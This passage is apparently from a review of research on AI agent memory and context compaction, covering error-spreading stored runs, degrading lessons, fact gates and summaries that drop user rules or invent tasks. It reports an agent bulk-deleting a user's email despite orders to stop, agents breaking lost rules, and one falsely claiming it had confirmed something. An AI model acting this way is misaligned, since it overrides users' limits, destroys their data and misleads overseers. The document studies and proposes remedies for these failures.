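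- A driving agent plans a car's path for the next three seconds. It retrieves the single stored run with the most similar vehicle state, goal and recent path.
- A network-intrusion agent reads measurements of traffic from connected devices and picks the most likely of 34 attack types. It retrieves three stored runs with similar measurements.

Each agent puts the retrieved runs into its prompt as worked examples. When it finishes a task, it can store the new run as a possible example for later tasks. All three agents started with a small memory of solved tasks (180 for the driving agent and 100 for the others). Xiong and colleagues compared four rules for adding to this memory. The scores are the share of correct answers or, for the driving agent, the share of planned paths that stayed close to the true one.

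| What the agent added to memory | Clinical | Driving | Network intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.89% | 40.53% | 60.25% |
| Every run | 13.04% | 32.48% | 60.00% |
| Runs that a language model approved | 31.35% | 37.03% | 60.67% |
| Only correct runs | 38.86% | 50.94% | 63.33% |

For the clinical and driving agents, storing everything was worse than storing nothing. Storing only correct runs was best for all three agents. The results in that last row are closer to an upper limit than to what a deployed agent would achieve, because the strict filter compared each run with the true answer, which a deployed agent does not have. Most of the runs used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 also benefited from stored correct runs in the driving test, but Xiong and colleagues tested them only with fixed or filtered memories, so the evidence that storing everything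 does harm comes from GPT-4o-mini.

A memory that stores everything is also larger than a filtered one, so the extra records might have done harm by being irrelevant rather than wrong. To check, the experimenters gave the driving agent the same retrieved examples but replaced each stored path with the true one. The agent did better at once, so the errors themselves were doing harm. Under the rule that stored everything, the benefit of correcting the paths grew as the memory filled up.

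The share of wrong records in a memory is a poor guide to the damage they do. With approved runs added to its memory, the clinical agent scored almost twice as high as with its fixed memory, although more than half of the added runs must have been wrong. "Approved" meant only that the model had signaled that it was finished. The agent added about 1,780 runs this way but answered only about 750 of its 2,392 questions correctly. The reason for the higher score is unclear. Perhaps a finished run contains working code for the database even when its answer is wrong, and the agent copies that code in later runs.

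### One wrong record and three later tasks

The clinical agent's procedure can spread an error. Suppose, for example, that the hospital's database has one row for each stay, so a patient admitted twice has two rows. A clinician asks how many patients had pneumonia. The agent's code counts rows instead of patients and returns 120, but the right answer is 100. The agent stores the run.

1. The next question is how many patients had sepsis. The wording is almost the same, so the search returns the pneumonia run. The agent reuses its code with one word changed, counts stays instead of patients, and stores the result.
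2. A clinician then asks about heart failure. Two of the four retrieved examples now count stays. They seem to support each other, although one is a copy of the other, and the agent counts stays again.
3. Somebody notices the pneumonia figure and deletes that run. When a question about strokes arrives, the search returns the sepsis and heart-failure runs, and the agent makes the same mistake.

The error has reached three tasks so far, and it now persists without the original entry.

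The strict filter would have kept the pneumonia run out of memory, because 120 does not match 100. But that filter compares only the answers. If no pneumonia patient had come back for a second stay, counting rows would have given the right number, and the flawed code would have entered memory as a correct run.

### Deleting records that keep failing

A record like that might still be detectable from its effects on later tasks. Xiong and colleagues tested a rule that deletes a record once the agent has used it about five times, if the agent's average result on those tasks is too low. For the clinical agent with the strict filter, the cutoff was 0.7, where 1 means that every task succeeded. If the agent used the record of the lucky pneumonia run six times and got two answers right, the average would be 0.33 and the rule would delete the record.

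When success was judged against the true answers, this rule raised the clinical agent's score from 38.89 to 42.65 percent and the network agent's from 63.33 to 67.67 percent. The driving agent gained less than one point. When a language model judged success instead, the network agent's score fell from 60.67 to 53.08 percent and the driving agent's from 37.04 to 34.02 percent. A weak judge lets wrong runs into memory and later deletes good ones.

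Some of the deleted records were correct. Xiong and colleagues found that many deleted records resembled the new task but had solutions that did not carry over to it, a problem they call misaligned experience replay. Judging a record by its results catches these cases, which a check for correctness would miss. They do not discuss one weakness of the method. The clinical agent retrieves four records at a time, and all four get the same score for the task, so a good record that is often retrieved with a bad one could be deleted.

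A simpler rule deletes records that the agent has not retrieved for a while. It cut the clinical agent's memory from 1,012 records to 302 with no loss of accuracy. Using both rules left 248 records and a score of 42.88 percent. Deleting unused records saves space, but by itself it does little against a wrong record for a common kind of task, because the agent keeps retrieving that record.

### Lessons that get worse with rewriting

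Many agents write short lessons from their runs instead of keeping the whole runs, and revise those lessons as they gain experience. A lesson takes up less space and can apply to more tasks. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, cited earlier for comparing rewritten lessons with raw records, also tested whether lessons go wrong when they come only from good runs.

The clearest test used 19 puzzles in the style of ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule from pairs of colored grids and applies it to new ones. GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 without any memory. The experimenters then gave it correct solutions to the same puzzles and had it write lessons from them. When it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved every puzzle, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. When it updated the lessons after each puzzle, its score fell to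 about 54 percent within ten rounds. Both versions had the same solutions, so the repeated updating caused the loss.

Ten repeats on a larger set of 33 puzzles gave average scores of 58.5 percent without memory, 55.1 percent after one pass through the puzzles and 38.5 percent after ten. The score without memory may be slightly too high, because the set contains only puzzles that the model had solved without memory. This selection cannot explain the drop between the first pass and the tenth.

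Newer models also lose early gains when they manage their own memory. GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent without memory, peaked at 80 with it, and fell to 68 by step 400. GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro also improved at first but ended at or below their starting scores. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40 to 58 percent, then fell to 48. Comparing the last score with the best one overstates the decline, since the best of many measurements is partly luck. Still, three of the four models ended with no benefit from memory.

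The study identifies three causes:

- **Misgrouping.** The model combines runs that do not belong together. When GPT-5.4 had to write lessons after every batch of eight puzzles, it often merged different kinds of puzzle into one lesson. When it could choose what to keep, it eventually stored examples of all six kinds, but this took 71 batches.
- **Interference.** A lesson loses the conditions under which it applies and starts to affect other tasks.
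- **Overfitting.** When the examples are too much alike, the lesson describes their details instead of the general method. Scores then stay level on exact repeats but collapse on simple variations.

A memory for ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, lost the conditions that limited when its lessons applied. After 200 updates, 21 of its 38 entries contained the instruction to "always illuminate targets with the desklamp during planning and fetching". The lamp matters only for tasks that involve examining an object under a light, which were 8 of the 48 test tasks. A useful entry about cooling and cleaning taking fewer steps than heating had also disappeared. The largest model tested with this memory completed 41 tasks at the start and 22 at the end, compared with 19 without any memory.

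A lesson that fits the puzzles it came from can also fail on the next one. In one run, the model went through a set of 19 puzzles of six kinds ten times and ended up with a single lesson. The lesson was to treat the largest object as a frame, erase the frame and everything outside it, and hollow out whatever was inside. The next puzzle only required erasing every shape of one color. GPT-5.4 got all ten test grids right without the lesson, but with the lesson in its prompt, it applied the frame procedure and got none right.

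Old lessons also distort new ones. In the earlier comparison, the model that only added lessons could see its old ones while it wrote. When the experimenters hid the old lessons, its score rose from 50.0 to 70.0 percent. An early mistake can therefore do harm even if nobody edits it, because the model uses it to interpret the next run.

### Wrong lessons that come back after deletion

Hiding old lessons from the writer does not fully solve this, because the runs may already reflect them. A wrong lesson leads the agent to act wrongly, the run records those actions, and the agent later draws the same wrong lesson from the run. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) call this loop error reproduction in *More Memory, Worse Agents*. In the hospital example, the agent might have written the lesson "to count patients, count rows". If somebody deletes that lesson, the records of the sepsis and heart-failure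 runs still show the agent counting rows, so it may write the lesson again.

Wang and colleagues break the loop into three probabilities. Let *q* be the chance that the runs behind a new lesson include one made with a faulty lesson in the prompt, α the chance that the new lesson is then faulty too, and η the chance that the memory stores it. The probability that all three happen is

*q* × α × η.

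With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, one new lesson in ten would be a stored fault of this kind. Deleting the old lesson leaves *q* unchanged at first, because the runs are still there. Removing those runs lowers *q*, and a filter on new lessons lowers η.

There is suggestive evidence that this loop operates in practice. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson if agents succeeded less often on tasks where they retrieved it. In most of six settings, new lessons from runs that had used a flagged lesson were more likely to be flagged themselves, by up to 55 percentage points. But hard tasks could produce the same pattern, because lessons about them would be flagged even if no error passed from one lesson to the next. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, and they do not report how many lessons came from each kind of run.

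Their remedy, anti-persistence, is to keep runs and their outcomes but not lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either uses them directly or writes guidance from them, which it discards when the task ends. The guidance can be action patterns or a plan drawn from successful runs, or a list of mistakes to avoid drawn from failed runs. A selector chooses among these options based on what worked on similar tasks.

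Wang and colleagues tested three models in simulations of household chores, online shopping and school science experiments. Each agent had ten rounds of 50 practice tasks, followed by tests on new tasks.

| What stayed in memory | Average success |
|---|---|
| Runs | 53.5% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Runs and lessons | 49.3% |
| Runs, with temporary guidance (anti-persistence) | 59.9% |

Adding lessons to the stored runs lowered the average, which agrees with the puzzle results. The advantage of anti-persistence is harder to interpret because that version also had the selector. A closer comparison kept the guidance for later tasks in one version and discarded it in the other, and discarding it was better in all four settings tested. With Llama-4-Scout, discarding it raised success on household chores from 26.7 to 54.7 percent. With the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, success rose only from 92.7 to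 96.0 percent.

Discarding good lessons hurts an agent's performance. On 30 tasks involving everyday apps, an agent succeeded 23 percent of the time with no lessons, 40 percent with correct ones and 20 percent with deliberately wrong ones. The gap between wrong lessons and none is a single task, so the experiment is stronger evidence that good lessons help than that bad ones do harm.

Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.5 review each new lesson on the shopping tasks and kept only the lessons it approved. The review raised the success rate of an agent with a lesson memory from 38.7 to 46.0 percent. But adding the approved lessons to the anti-persistence agent lowered its success rate from 56.0 to 44.0 percent. The approved lessons may still have been too general for the task at hand, or they may have displaced more useful guidance.

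Raw runs are not safe to reuse by default, as the clinical and driving agents showed. Raw runs worked well in the two newer studies partly because the experimenters supplied correct solutions or the simulator reported which runs had succeeded. Even clearly labeled runs may mislead a model once it starts to generalize from them. In another of the puzzle experiments, GPT-5.4 received failed attempts marked as failures so that it could remove bad lessons. It used them to write a new lesson about shifting the strokes of "glyph-like objects". No puzzle in the set worked that way, and the idea came from a code fragment that recurred in the failed attempts.

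### Checking a record before storing it

An agent at work rarely has a simulator to show which runs succeeded, but it can still check a new entry against its source. *ConsistencyGate* (Zhang and Li, 2026) proposes doing this for facts just before they enter memory. Existing filters usually score a candidate fact on how relevant, novel or recent it is. If a document states that Alice graduated in 2012 and the agent extracts 2015, such a filter would score the wrong date as highly as the right one. If the memory already holds the right date, the wrong one may score even higher because it looks more novel.

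ConsistencyGate gives the source and the candidate fact to a language model and asks for a support score between 0 and 1. It repeats the question *K* times and averages the scores:

support = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ) / *K*.

The recommended settings are five repetitions and a threshold of 0.7. If the scores for Alice's wrong date were 0, 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 0.2, the average would be 0.1 and the gate would reject it. The five calls take about a third of a second per fact.

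Zhang and Li tested the gate on equal numbers of correct and false facts. The counts below follow from the rates they report for the model Qwen2.5-32B.

| Test | False facts stored | Correct facts rejected | False share of stored facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short synthetic texts | about 12 of 1,000 | almost none | 1.2% |
| Long conversations (LoCoMo) | 15 of 50 | 21 of 50 | 34.1% |
| Conversations about personal details (MSC) | 22 of 41 | 3 of 41 | 36.7% |

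The synthetic test was easy. It used only five source texts, some false facts had the words "which is incorrect" attached, and the same model wrote and checked the facts. The conversation results are much weaker than they look in the last column. The gate let through more than half of the false personal details, although it reduced the false share of stored facts from 50 percent to 36.7 percent. Llama-3.3-70B, a stronger checker, let in only about 8 of the 50 false facts from the long conversations, but it also rejected 16 of the 50 correct ones.

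In the conversation tests, the gate compared each new fact with the agent's memory rather than the original conversation. The experimenters had already put the correct version of every fact in that memory, which helped the gate. It would not have this help if an agent made an honest mistake about a new subject. But a check against the original text might recognize more of the correct facts, because the memory contained only fragments. For example, the gate scored the true statement "Calvin went to a car show with his dad" zero because the related entry was a longer sentence mainly about something else.

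Some of the apparent misses may also be harmless. One planted error changed the date of a dance class, but the memory software dropped the date when it extracted the fact. The gate then accepted "Jon and Gina attended a dance class together", which counted as a false fact even though the false date was gone.

When the gate rejects a correct fact, the agent loses it unless it comes up again. The tests don't show this loss because the correct facts were already in memory. On conversations without planted errors, however, the agent's answers scored almost the same with the gate (0.267) as when it stored everything (0.271). Many of the rejected facts probably didn't matter for the questions in that test.

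The gate cannot detect errors in the source itself. In the hospital example, the output of the pneumonia run gives 120 patients, so a record with that number would be fully supported. The gate would reject a copying error, such as 210 for 120, but accept the wrong count. Checking a lesson against its original run has the same limit, because the run does count rows. To catch the mistake, a person or program has to count the patients in the database.

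## Context summaries that lose the user's rules

A record can also mislead an agent even when every statement in it is true. Compaction, which shortens an agent's working history to fit the context window, can leave out a rule the user set.

### How compaction works

Codex, Claude Code, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, all popular coding agents, follow roughly the same procedure, which Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues (2026) describe in *Context Compaction Theory*:

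1. The software counts the tokens in the conversation and starts compaction when the count passes a threshold, usually somewhat below the model's limit.
2. It sends the conversation to the model with a fixed prompt asking for a summary.
3. The summary replaces the conversation, and the agent continues from it.
4. When the context window fills up again, the model summarizes the first summary together with everything since.

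According to Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, after summarizing a conversation, Claude Code reloads its system prompt, its memory notes and the project's instruction file, `CLAUDE.md`, word for word from disk. It also rereads up to five recently modified files, but restores only the path of any file longer than 5,000 tokens. It drops full tool outputs and the model's intermediate reasoning. A rule that the user typed into the chat stays in context only if the summary restates it.

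Suppose a user opens a session with "don't touch the billing module" and the agent's first summary omits this rule. The agent writes each later summary from the previous one and the newer messages, so the rule stays missing unless the user repeats it or the agent rereads the original message.

Most of these programs store the full transcript, but summarizing it from scratch each time would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues calculate that using Claude Fable 5 to turn 800,000 tokens of history into a 100,000-token summary would take about 26 minutes and cost about $13.

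### Steady scores and missing rules

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested how compaction affects an agent's performance on long jobs. They used one agent program, OpenCode, with four models: Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview. The jobs came from three benchmarks: PaperBench (reproducing machine-learning papers), ProgramBench (rebuilding a program from a runnable copy and its documentation) and PostTrainBench (training a small language model).

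They compared five methods of compaction:

- The model summarizes its own work, which is the default.
- The software also replaces old tool outputs with a placeholder.
- The software also saves the full history to a file that the agent can open.
- The software removes the model's earlier reasoning before the summary.
- A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, writes the summary.

No method clearly beat the default. For Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which have context windows of about a million tokens, scores were nearly the same whether compaction started at 160,000 or 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, scored 0.38 on PaperBench at the lowest threshold and about 0.60 from 260,000 tokens upward. Gemini rarely compacted, so its results are weak evidence about compaction. Each benchmark contributed only a few tasks, with two runs per setting, and the PostTrainBench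 scores varied too much to support a conclusion.

Compaction did more harm to the rules than to the scores. ProgramBench's opening message forbids the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything but an original implementation. Another model checked whether each summary still stated these three rules. On average, summaries omitted 0.92 of the three rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth.

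| Model | Rules missing per summary (of 3) | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 0% |

Part of the rise probably comes from the mix of models. At the lowest threshold, the two GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run and Claude Opus 4.6 about five times, so the later summaries came mostly from the GPT models, which drop more rules anyway. Still, about a third of the rules survived ten summaries, whereas only about 2 percent would have if every summary had the same 69 percent chance of keeping a rule as the first. This may be because a model can copy the rules from a previous summary that already lists them.

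Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions from SWE-chat, a collection of conversations between people and coding agents. They extracted 269 instructions that users gave before a compaction and checked the next summary for each one. The summaries dropped 19 percent of them, or 24.5 percent according to a second, stricter judge. They dropped only 6 percent of feature requirements, such as a button the user wanted, but 36 percent of instructions on how to work and 37 percent of instructions on what to leave alone.

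The likely reason is that an agent can reread its progress from disk, but not the user's rules. If a summary omits the button, the half-written code for it is still in the project. Obeying "don't touch the billing module" changes no file, so the rule is recorded only in the conversation. Salle and colleagues suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without the rule. The models left rules out even though the summary prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist".

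This also explains the steady scores. The benchmarks set the goal at the start, keep the agent's files and have no user who adds instructions later, so compaction discards little that affects the grade.

### An inbox cleared without permission

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to go through her email and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction included "don't action until I tell you to" (post reproduced in Willison, 2026). The agent began deleting email in bulk and continued after she typed several orders to stop, so she ran to the computer to shut it down. Goldman (2026) reports in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. According to Yue, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, which lost her instruction.

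That explanation is plausible but incomplete. Yue had earlier deleted the instructions she could find telling the agent to be proactive, and according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she wondered whether she had missed one. A lost rule also does not explain why the agent carried on after new orders to stop.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with the model gpt-oss-120b and an inbox of 460 emails. The agent had to suggest deletions and wait for approval, which it never received. They ran it up to the first compaction 20 times, then continued from each summary separately with five prompts, such as "Keep going", for 100 sessions in all.

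The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward it deleted email in 30 of the 100 sessions. The summary had dropped the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted email in 28 of them (37 percent), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule. In some of those 28 sessions, the summary had also changed the task to deletion, which is a separate error. The sessions share only 20 summaries, so the exact rates are uncertain. When the first message after compaction repeated the rule, the agent deleted email in 13 sessions instead of 30. In one of those 13, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

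### How often agents break a rule they have lost

The inbox test used one model and one rule. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke a rule that was in view, but after one compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 percent of runs. Three models then judged, by majority vote, whether the rule had survived in 81 of the compacted histories. There were no violations in the 18 where it had survived, and violations in 40 percent of the 63 where it was missing.

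In a further test, Chen changed only whether the summary included the rule. The model GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60 percent of runs when the summary omitted it and in none when Chen put it back. The model that writes the summary can matter more than the one that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules 7 percent of the time when it used its own summaries and 53 percent of the time when it used DeepSeek's.

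The increase in violations also depended on the type of rule. The violation rate rose from 0 to 50 percent for company rules that a model could not guess, but by only 6 percentage points for prohibitions that models usually respect anyway, such as a ban on deleting a production database. Most of a user's own instructions are also rules that a model could not guess.

In ordinary work the effect is much harder to see. Salle and colleagues checked whether ProgramBench agents broke a rule between one compaction and the next, excluding runs that had already broken one before their first compaction. All 26 violations were of the ban on internet use. Agents broke it after 1.8 percent of the summaries that had dropped it and 0.9 percent of those that had kept it. In the SWE-chat sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that came up again (29 percent) and 26 of the 137 preserved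 ones (19 percent). Violations were more common in both datasets when the summary had dropped the instruction, but both differences could easily be due to chance.

In 10 of the 12 ProgramBench runs in which Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule, it first did so before any compaction, so compaction cannot explain those first violations.

These results are consistent with Chen's. A lost rule does harm only if the work runs into it and the agent then breaks it. In Chen's scenarios the work always runs into the rule, because every scenario ends with a request for the forbidden action. But a ProgramBench agent may work from one compaction to the next with no reason to go online, and half of the instructions dropped in SWE-chat never came up again. An agent whose whole job is clearing an inbox, however, is almost certain to run into a rule such as "don't delete anything yet".

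### Why one study found that 17 percent of rules survive

Wang and colleagues also produced the widely repeated figure that about 17 percent of user constraints survive compaction. They placed one of 15 rules, such as "use metric, not imperial", in the first message of a history of about 100,000 tokens (220,000 for GPT-5.4-mini) and checked whether the summary still included it. Salle and colleagues found a much higher figure, 81 percent, in SWE-chat.

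The 17 percent figure matches the unweighted mean of very different results from eight compaction setups and three kinds of history. Six of the setups used open-weight models or just cut text, and they kept 6 percent of the rules on average. The other two used GPT-5.4-mini and kept 50 percent on average, with results ranging from 7 to 98 percent depending on the prompt and the history.

The test also made the rules harder to retain than they might otherwise be. Each rule appeared once, at the very start, and two of the three kinds of history were assembled from separate conversations on similar topics. In one setup, gpt-oss-120b kept 36 percent of the rules that came at the start, 57 percent of those in the middle and 80 percent of those at the end. Retention reached about 90 percent on histories of only 10,000 tokens.

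SWE-chat was easier because its sessions ran on Claude Code and more than a third of the instructions were feature requirements, which summaries tend to keep. Counting only instructions about how the agent should work lowers the survival rate from 81 to 64 percent.

Wang and colleagues also tested 126 real constraints from software bug reports, in the coding runs that had followed them, and no setup kept more than 28.6 percent. Artificial histories therefore don't fully explain the gap. The model that writes the summary probably accounts for much of the rest. On ProgramBench, summaries kept an average of 9 percent of the rules with GPT-5.3-Codex, 41 percent with GPT-5.4 and 83 percent with Claude Opus 4.6, so neither 17 nor 81 percent is a safe guess for another agent.

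### Keeping rules out of the summary's reach

The best-supported remedy is pinning, in which the software stores the rules separately and adds them back word for word after every compaction. In Chen's tests, pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and used about 47 tokens. The agents still completed 99 percent of the permitted actions, so pinning did not make them too cautious.

Chen's software started with the rule already identified. Wang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which a small model reads each user message and adds any lasting rule to a list. The list kept 90 to 95 percent of the rules. Compliance rose from about 54 percent to between 93 and 96 percent on two-choice test questions, which agents without the rule already answered correctly about half the time. Telling the summarizing model more firmly to preserve rules helped much less, raising retention on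 the stitched chat histories from 1 percent to 25 percent with one model and from 3 percent to 38 percent with another.

The list is itself shared state and can contain errors. It missed about 12 percent of rules about actions, the kind that protected Yue's inbox, which was its highest miss rate for any category. The procedure also has no step for removing rules. If a user later says "go ahead and delete them", the old prohibition stays on the list and returns after the next compaction, when the summary may no longer include the permission.

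Claude Code users can pin a rule by hand by moving it to the `CLAUDE.md` file in the project's main folder. Anthropic advises this for any rule that must persist, because instructions tied to particular subfolders are summarized away along with the conversation. Chen's results support the general idea, since rules in a protected system message showed no loss.

A program can also check the summary before the agent uses it. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) proposes a design in which a model looks for each pinned rule in the new summary, and the software blocks or repairs the summary if one is missing. The check doesn't cover rules that were never pinned.

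Hiding old tool outputs makes summaries less frequent. Anthropic describes clearing results that the agent can fetch again, while keeping a record of each call and leaving the user's messages unchanged. On PaperBench, this method scored about as well as the default. But Salle and colleagues combined it with summaries, as OpenCode does, so a long enough session is still summarized. The method could plausibly help preserve the user's rules, but their comparison covers scores, not whether rules survive.

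Saving the full history did not help the agents. Scores on PaperBench stayed close to the default for the two models with long context windows and fell from 0.38 to about 0.24 for GPT-5.3-Codex. An agent that has lost a rule has no particular reason to search an old transcript for it. The transcript is more useful to whoever investigates afterward. Shah and Kathrotia's design stores a pointer to it at each compaction, so an investigator can compare it with the summary and find where a rule disappeared.

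## Context summaries that add tasks nobody set

Compaction can also add instructions that no user gave. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined 26,881 entries in 667 summaries that GPT-5.6 Luna wrote in OpenClaw's format. The same model had also been the agent, attempting each of 90 tasks three times in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps.

### What counts as supported

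An entry is supported if its content comes from an environment output (what a tool or app returned) or from the previous summary. The user's original request doesn't count as a source, because it stays word for word in the context window and the agent can reread it. Jev, a model that outputs a probability instead of text, scored each entry, and Min and Chen treated entries scoring below 0.5 as unsupported.

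| Section of the summary | Entries | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Exact identifiers | 14,444 | 3.4% |
| Constraints and rules | 4,183 | 11.1% |
| Decisions | 4,270 | 21.0% |
| Open to-dos | 2,600 | 67.7% |
| Pending user requests | 1,384 | 86.1% |

An unsupported entry may still be true. OpenClaw's software puts the user's request at the top of the pending requests in every summary, and this copy has no source under this definition. Such copies could make up almost half of the 1,384 entries in that section, so the 86.1 percent figure is a poor measure of how many entries were invented.

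Min and Chen call all these shares upper bounds because Jev often misses support that exists. Their check suggests that the true shares are much lower. Language-model annotators reviewed 300 decisions and to-dos, and the published rates imply that the annotators found about 18 percent unsupported, while Jev would have flagged about 46 percent.

### A film list sent to a friend

One AppWorld task shows how a summary entry can change what the user asked for:

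1. The user asks the agent to reply to a friend, Leslie, with film titles "as per their request". The right titles therefore depend on what Leslie asked for.
2. The agent finds a note that lists films.
3. The context window fills up, and the summary records a to-do: "Send Leslie the comma-separated movie list by text message".
4. The agent sends every title in the note, including films that Leslie had not asked for.

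The to-do includes the recipient and the format but omits the condition that selects the titles. The user's wording was still in the context window, so the agent could have noticed the difference. But the to-do looks like a decision someone has already made, and it is easier to carry out than the request.

Of the 270 runs, 44 failed. Min and Chen excluded nine of these failures because the benchmark's own solution compared seconds with minutes. In 29 of the other 35, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific summary entry. The annotators found no support for 22 of these entries, tool outputs that contradicted 3, and support for the other 4.

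In 15 of the 29 runs, the entry restated the task with a different meaning, as with the films. In five, it included a deliverable that the user hadn't requested. For example, one user asked only for a refund, but the summary added "Verify and report the resulting transaction", and the agent submitted 8217 as its answer when no answer was expected.

The finding that 29 of 35 failures followed a summary entry probably overstates the harm from summaries. An agent with a to-do list will often be carrying out one of its entries whether it fails or succeeds, and the study doesn't report a matching figure for successful runs. On a separate set of AppWorld tasks, the same model failed in 16 percent of runs with its full history and 23 percent with summaries, so it would probably have made many of these mistakes without summaries. Nine of the 35 failures also came from variants of one task. Counting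 each kind of failure once per task type leaves 19 failures, of which 15 followed a summary entry.

### Prompts that ask for next steps

Min and Chen collected 29 published summary prompts from agent software and found that 21 ask for decisions or next steps. The Codex prompt, which *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026) reproduces in full, asks for "What remains to be done (clear next steps)". The default prompt in Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, also asks for next steps, according to the institute's documentation page *Compaction*.

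The request is sensible, since an agent that has lost its history needs to know where it was. But tool outputs mostly record what has happened, not what the agent should do about it, so the summarizing model has to work out the plan itself. It can't look anything up first, because OpenClaw's prompt limits its output to the summary. The software also sends the summary back once if any of five headings is missing, including "Open TODOs" and "Pending user asks".

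The survey shows that such prompts are common, but the study did not test a prompt that asked only for facts. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (Chu, 2026) offers a partial test with a different kind of invention, made-up permissions or restrictions in summaries. Two small open-weight models ran with a system prompt that included the sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing that sentence with one that limited approvals to those named in the rules or the user's request cut invented restrictions from 1.8 to 0.3 percent of summaries on new tasks.

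Vague wording can encourage inventions, but they may begin before the agent receives the summary prompt. In 46 of 64 earlier cases, Chu found that the agent had linked approval to the restricted action in its reasoning before compaction, often as a guess. One agent thought it "might need approval" before publishing. A summary that lists "request approval" as a next step turns that guess into an instruction. In a small comparison, a summary prompt with fixed headings, including one for next steps, produced no more invented restrictions than the plain prompt.

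### Verdicts that agents take for their own

Some software adds a warning to the summary. Hermes, another agent program, tells the agent to treat the summary as background and not as active instructions, and Codex introduces it as another model's work. A case study suggests that agents can still lose track of who concluded what.

Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, restarted one coding session many times from just before its first compaction. The agent ran on the model Qwen3.8-27B. To clean up text that a user copies with the mouse, it had just decided to intercept the copy inside a program called Pi. It had written this decision only in its private reasoning, which Pi's summarizer does not see.

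In 26 of 35 restarts, the summary included the unqualified claim that an extension could not do this. Some agents then treated the claim as their own finding. One wrote "I confirmed earlier there's no public API" for intercepting the copy, though it had not confirmed this. Agents continued with the original plan in 13 of the 35 restarts, compared with all 15 restarts without compaction.

The missing decision may have contributed more to that loss than the false verdict did, because an agent without the decision had to settle the same doubts again. Woolford and Suzuki found no clear link between a summary's description of the method and whether the agent returned to it, and several agents overturned a strongly negative summary after rereading the code.

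### Four new entries in every summary

A rule that a summary drops usually stays lost, but most unsupported decisions and to-dos are gone by the next summary. About 20.5 percent reappear there, and 5.3 percent are still present three summaries later. Supported ones disappear almost as quickly (22.6 percent reappear in the next summary), so the summarizing model is not selectively removing the entries it invented.

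However, the number of unsupported decisions and to-dos hardly changes over a run. Min and Chen counted an average of 4.3 in the first summary, 3.9 in the second and 3.8 in later ones. Almost all of these must be new, because the definition counts an entry as supported if it carries over from the previous summary, even if it was invented there.

Cleaning one summary therefore achieves little. In a run with five summaries, removing every unsupported decision and to-do from the first would eliminate about four of roughly 20. These entries usually disappear from later summaries soon, but the agent can act on them before they do. Once Leslie has received the wrong list, its absence from the next summary doesn't undo the mistake.

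### Source-judged pruning

Min and Chen propose a filter that runs after every compaction. It can delete entries but never rewrites or adds any.

1. The summarizing model writes its summary as usual.
2. A program splits the summary into entries, one per bullet point. For each entry, it runs a keyword search over the tool outputs since the last compaction and collects the best-matching passages.
3. Jev receives all the entries with those passages, the previous summary and the user's request. For each entry *k*, it returns *pₖ*, the probability that the entry contains information from a tool output or the previous summary and not only a plan, a decision or a reading of the task.
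4. The program keeps entry *k* if *pₖ* ≥ 0.5 and deletes it otherwise.
5. The agent continues from the remaining entries, which also serve as the previous summary at the next compaction.

In one task, a user wanted a copy of yesterday's habit log "except I did not meditate today". The log recorded each habit as yes or no, so the agent should have changed meditation to "no". The summary recorded a decision to leave meditation out, and the agent deleted the line, failing in two of three runs. With the filter on, Jev scored the corresponding entry 0.15 and the program removed it. The agent went back to the user's wording and succeeded in all three runs.

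The main tests used AppWorld and OfficeBench, a set of office tasks, and counted the tasks that an agent solved on all three attempts.

| Tasks and model | Full history | OpenClaw summary | Summary after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, GPT-5.6 Luna | 78.6% | 64.3% | 73.2% |
| AppWorld, MiniMax-M3 | 73.8% | 55.4% | 62.5% |
| OfficeBench, GPT-5.6 Luna | 75.8% | 68.4% | 73.7% |
| OfficeBench, MiniMax-M3 | 72.6% | 74.7% | 76.8% |

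The gains range from 2.1 to 8.9 percentage points. The smallest amounts to only two of OfficeBench's 95 tasks, and in that setting the average success rate over single attempts fell by one point. The AppWorld gains, of 15 and 12 tasks out of 168, are more convincing, but it is less certain that they come from removing unsupported entries. Min and Chen examined the ten AppWorld tasks where pruning helped GPT-5.6 Luna most and traced the original failure to an unsupported entry in only four of them.

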